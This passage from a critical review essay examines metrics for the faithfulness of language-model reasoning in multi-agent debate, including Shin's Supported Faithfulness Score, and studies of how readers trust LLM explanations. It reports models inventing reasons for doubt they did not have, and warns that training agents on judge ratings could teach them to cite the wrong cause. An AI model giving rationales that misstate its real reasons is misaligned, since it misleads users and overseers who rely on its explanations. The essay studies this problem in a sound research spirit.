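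To compute its Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS), GPT-4o first splits the reasoning into separate claims, such as "xenon was discovered in 1898". A program then compares each claim with each passage of the supplied evidence. It measures how similar they are in meaning and multiplies the result by 1 if a second program finds that the passage entails the claim, or by 0 if it doesn't. Each claim keeps its best result from any passage, and the SFS is the average over all N claims:

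s = maximum over passages of (similarity × entailment)

SFS = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Suppose an argument makes three claims. The evidence entails two of them, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6. The third has a similarity of 0.9, but no passage entails it, so it scores 0. The SFS is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.47. A correct paraphrase loses points for its different wording, and an agent that copied the evidence would score close to 1.

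Despite its name, the SFS measures groundedness, not faithfulness to the model's reasons. The sentence about 1898 would score well if a passage gave those dates. The sentence about the dissenters, the only true explanation, would get no credit. It would either score 0, because no passage about noble gases mentions how the agents voted, or be left out of the calculation, because Shin excludes claims about how the reasoning was done.

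### What the score showed in debates

Shin had GPT-4o assess 300 claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with evidence from research abstracts. The table shows eight of the 16 procedures.

| Procedure | Accuracy | SFS |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering directly | 0.588 | 0.349 |
| One model questioning itself step by step | 0.541 | 0.221 |
| DebateCV | 0.517 | 0.200 |
| SocraSynth debate | 0.481 | 0.213 |
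| Debate with retrieved passages | 0.494 | 0.204 |
| Debate with majority voting | 0.536 | 0.006 |
| Socratic questioning without fresh evidence | 0.353 | 0.308 |
| Socratic questioning with fresh evidence (EGSR) | 0.482 | 0.343 |

The paper's main example is DebateCV, which Shin describes as a conformity-vote form of debate. It kept 88% of the accuracy of direct answers, but its SFS was 43% lower. Shin uses the term "Debate Trap" for cases like this, where debate mostly preserves accuracy but the reasoning loses its connection with the evidence. But accuracy still fell from 58.8% to 51.7%, so the answers may have got worse too. A single model that questioned itself had an SFS of only 0.221, so the score can fall without any other agents. And on 1,000 more general claims from a second dataset, FEVER, the SocraSynth debate lowered the SFS by only 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.12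 on SciFact.

Claims can be true even when the SFS is low. Shin also measured factual correctness with FActScore, and the procedures ranked in the opposite order, with 0.59 for SocraSynth and 0.32 for direct answers. Shin attributes this to debaters writing fluent, accurate text that has little to do with the supplied evidence. The debaters may also have used relevant facts from memory, which the SFS would count as unsupported.

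The fall to 0.006 under majority voting, 1.7% of the score for direct answers, is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning, because the output was a verdict of about 30 characters with practically no claims to check. The agents may have exchanged well-supported arguments before they voted, but one would have to score those arguments to find out. The statistics are also unclear, since the difference from direct answers is −0.343 but lies outside the 95% interval reported with the result, −0.222 to −0.193. Shin reports the same collapse for another procedure, UDPO, although the paper's results table gives UDPO an SFS of 0.207.

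Shin's remedy is Evidence-Grounded Socratic Reasoning (EGSR). One agent reasons about the claim, a second asks questions about points that seem poorly supported, and a third answers them by going back to the evidence. With EGSR, the SFS recovered to 0.343, or 98% of the score for direct answers, but accuracy was 48.2%, lower than in DebateCV.

The questioning format seems to matter more than access to fresh evidence, although Shin credits the recovery to the evidence. In the other rows of the table, Socratic questioning without fresh evidence already reached 0.308, about three quarters of the way from DebateCV to EGSR, while debate with retrieved passages stayed at 0.204. EGSR also builds its output from answers it has checked against the evidence, which would raise the SFS whatever led the model to its verdict.

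### A bound on closed debates

Shin also gives a mathematical argument that debate can't improve grounding by itself. It uses mutual information, I(E; O), which measures how much the agents' output O reduces uncertainty about the evidence E. If the agents receive the evidence once, and each later round depends only on the output of the round before, the evidence and outputs form a chain, E → O⁰ → O¹ → O², and so on. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

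I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ)

It is like translating a French novel into German from an English translation. If the English version leaves out a chapter, the German translator can't restore it without the original.

Shin points out that the bound does not hold if the agents reread the evidence each round, for example when the debate prompts repeat it, because they can then pick up details that earlier rounds missed. The bound also doesn't apply to Collaborative Calibration when its fact-checking agents consult a search engine. The paper puts its debate prompts in supplementary material, so it doesn't establish which of its debates meet the condition for the bound.

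Under the inequality, the information can stay the same even in a closed debate. Merging two outputs that differ only in phrasing, for example, loses nothing about the evidence, contrary to Shin's claim that some loss is certain whenever a step turns different outputs into the same one, as a vote does.

Mutual information also differs from groundedness. An agent that always claimed the opposite of what the evidence supports would preserve much information about the evidence, since anyone who knew the agent's habit could work out the truth, but its SFS would be 0. Shin acknowledges that the SFS doesn't estimate mutual information directly, yet treats the decline in SFS over the rounds as confirmation of the bound.

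The decline is small. In the SocraSynth debates, the SFS was 0.156 in the first round, 0.125 in the fourth and 0.131 in the fifth. Most of the gap to the 0.349 for direct answers was there before the agents had responded to one another, and the bound has no bearing on that part. (The comparison is rough, because the SocraSynth debates as a whole scored 0.213, higher than any of these rounds.)

### Raters who hardly agree

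Shin had ten people rate the reasoning for 30 FEVER claims in Korean, and three people rate it for 200 SciFact claims in English. They rated faithfulness from 1 to 5 and noted whether the reasoning contained an unsupported claim.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the faithfulness ratings, it was at most 0.018. All three English raters gave the same rating to only 4.5% of the items, and their ratings differed by at least three points on 25%. Kappa is a strict measure for such a scale because it treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, but three-point gaps are serious even under a measure that accounts for distance.

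The English raters agreed more on whether an explanation made an unsupported claim, with kappas between pairs of raters from 0.15 to 0.58. They could check this against the evidence, but they could not tell from the text whether an explanation gave the model's real reasons. Asking about unsupported claims still did not prevent careless or idiosyncratic rating. In the Korean group, one rater found unsupported claims in every item and another in 5% of them. CLUE's raters, who ranked explanations on more general qualities, also agreed little.

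Two people rated both the Korean and the English items, and Shin presents the changes in their ratings as evidence that human judgement is unstable. The reported figures imply that one averaged 1.97 on the Korean items and 2.77 on the English ones, while the other averaged 4.68 and 3.28, so they were much closer to each other on the English items. But the language, the dataset and the items had all changed, so some of the difference between each person's two averages may reflect the texts.

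Shin planned to test whether the SFS correlates with human ratings but dropped the test because the ratings were too unreliable. Shin argues that the SFS is more stable than human ratings because it ranked the procedures in the same order when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than GPT-4o, split the texts into claims. But the comparison covered only three procedures, and two random rankings of three items agree one time in six.

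In another small test, Shin used 15 items that the bound predicted to be unfaithful. The human raters identified none of them, while six language models identified an average of six and the best model identified nine. But the correct answers came from the theory being tested, and every item was labeled unfaithful, so a model that called everything unfaithful would have scored 15 out of 15.

### Longer explanations and readers' trust

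Agreement among raters wouldn't help if they all made the same mistake. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) compares the links readers see between sentences of a model's reasoning with the links found by experiment. In the experiments, the researchers remove one earlier sentence at a time and check whether the model then writes a later sentence differently. They conclude that readers perceive the wrong links. Someone who reads "the date doesn't settle the question" followed by "so I am less confident" will naturally assume that the first sentence led to the second.

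In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. With ordinary explanations, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. Scores based on the models' own token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78.

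A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while some participants saw only a statement of about nine words that the model was or wasn't sure of its answer. People trusted the short explanations more than the bare statements, and the long ones most. The extra text didn't help them judge the answers, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance. Specialists might get more out of a detailed explanation, since most participants weren't experts. Their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions given to GPT-3.5 were 51% correct, compared with 52% for the model's.

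In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking claims were less confident with a model's explanations than with retrieved passages. Their confidence in wrong judgements was still above 0.6 on average.

Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment also produced explanations very similar to confidence rationales, and their cause is known. The prompts told the models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their actual confidence. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. When told to say it was not sure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The instruction caused the doubt, and the model invented a reason for it. Across the experiment, explanations that expressed doubt lowered readers' confidence in the answers.

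### What ratings can catch

These invented doubts could still be useful. Steyvers and colleagues simulated matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two happened to agree, so that readers saw "not sure" when the model's token probabilities indicated low confidence. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though the reasons for doubt were no more faithful than before. The explanations would have failed a faithfulness test, but a rating of usefulness could have captured how they helped readers.

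Faithfulness tests don't detect factual errors. Suppose an agent lowers its confidence because another agent claimed that neon was discovered in 1895, and it truthfully gives that claim as its reason. The rationale passes a perturbation test because the false claim did lower the score, but a judge or fact-checker can spot the wrong date. A user deciding whether to rely on the score needs to know about the error as much as about the cause. Raters can also assess a single rationale, whereas a perturbation test often assesses rationales only as a group.

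A judge could also catch some false rationales if it had the record of the debate. Keramati and colleagues' judge receives the agent's full instructions and its response. With the same access in Collaborative Calibration, a judge could flag a rationale that mentions unanimous agreement when the prompt listed two dissenters, or one that describes how the agent arrived at its answer when the system had assigned that answer. It would still accept the sentence about 1898, which is true and relevant but had no effect on the score.

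Researchers could measure how serious this weakness is by having judges rate rationales from reruns in which the cause is known. For runs where the headcount moved the score and the argument didn't, they would compare ratings of rationales that cite the headcount with ratings of equally long ones that cite the argument. If the rationales citing the argument received higher ratings, training agents on such ratings would teach them to give the wrong reason.
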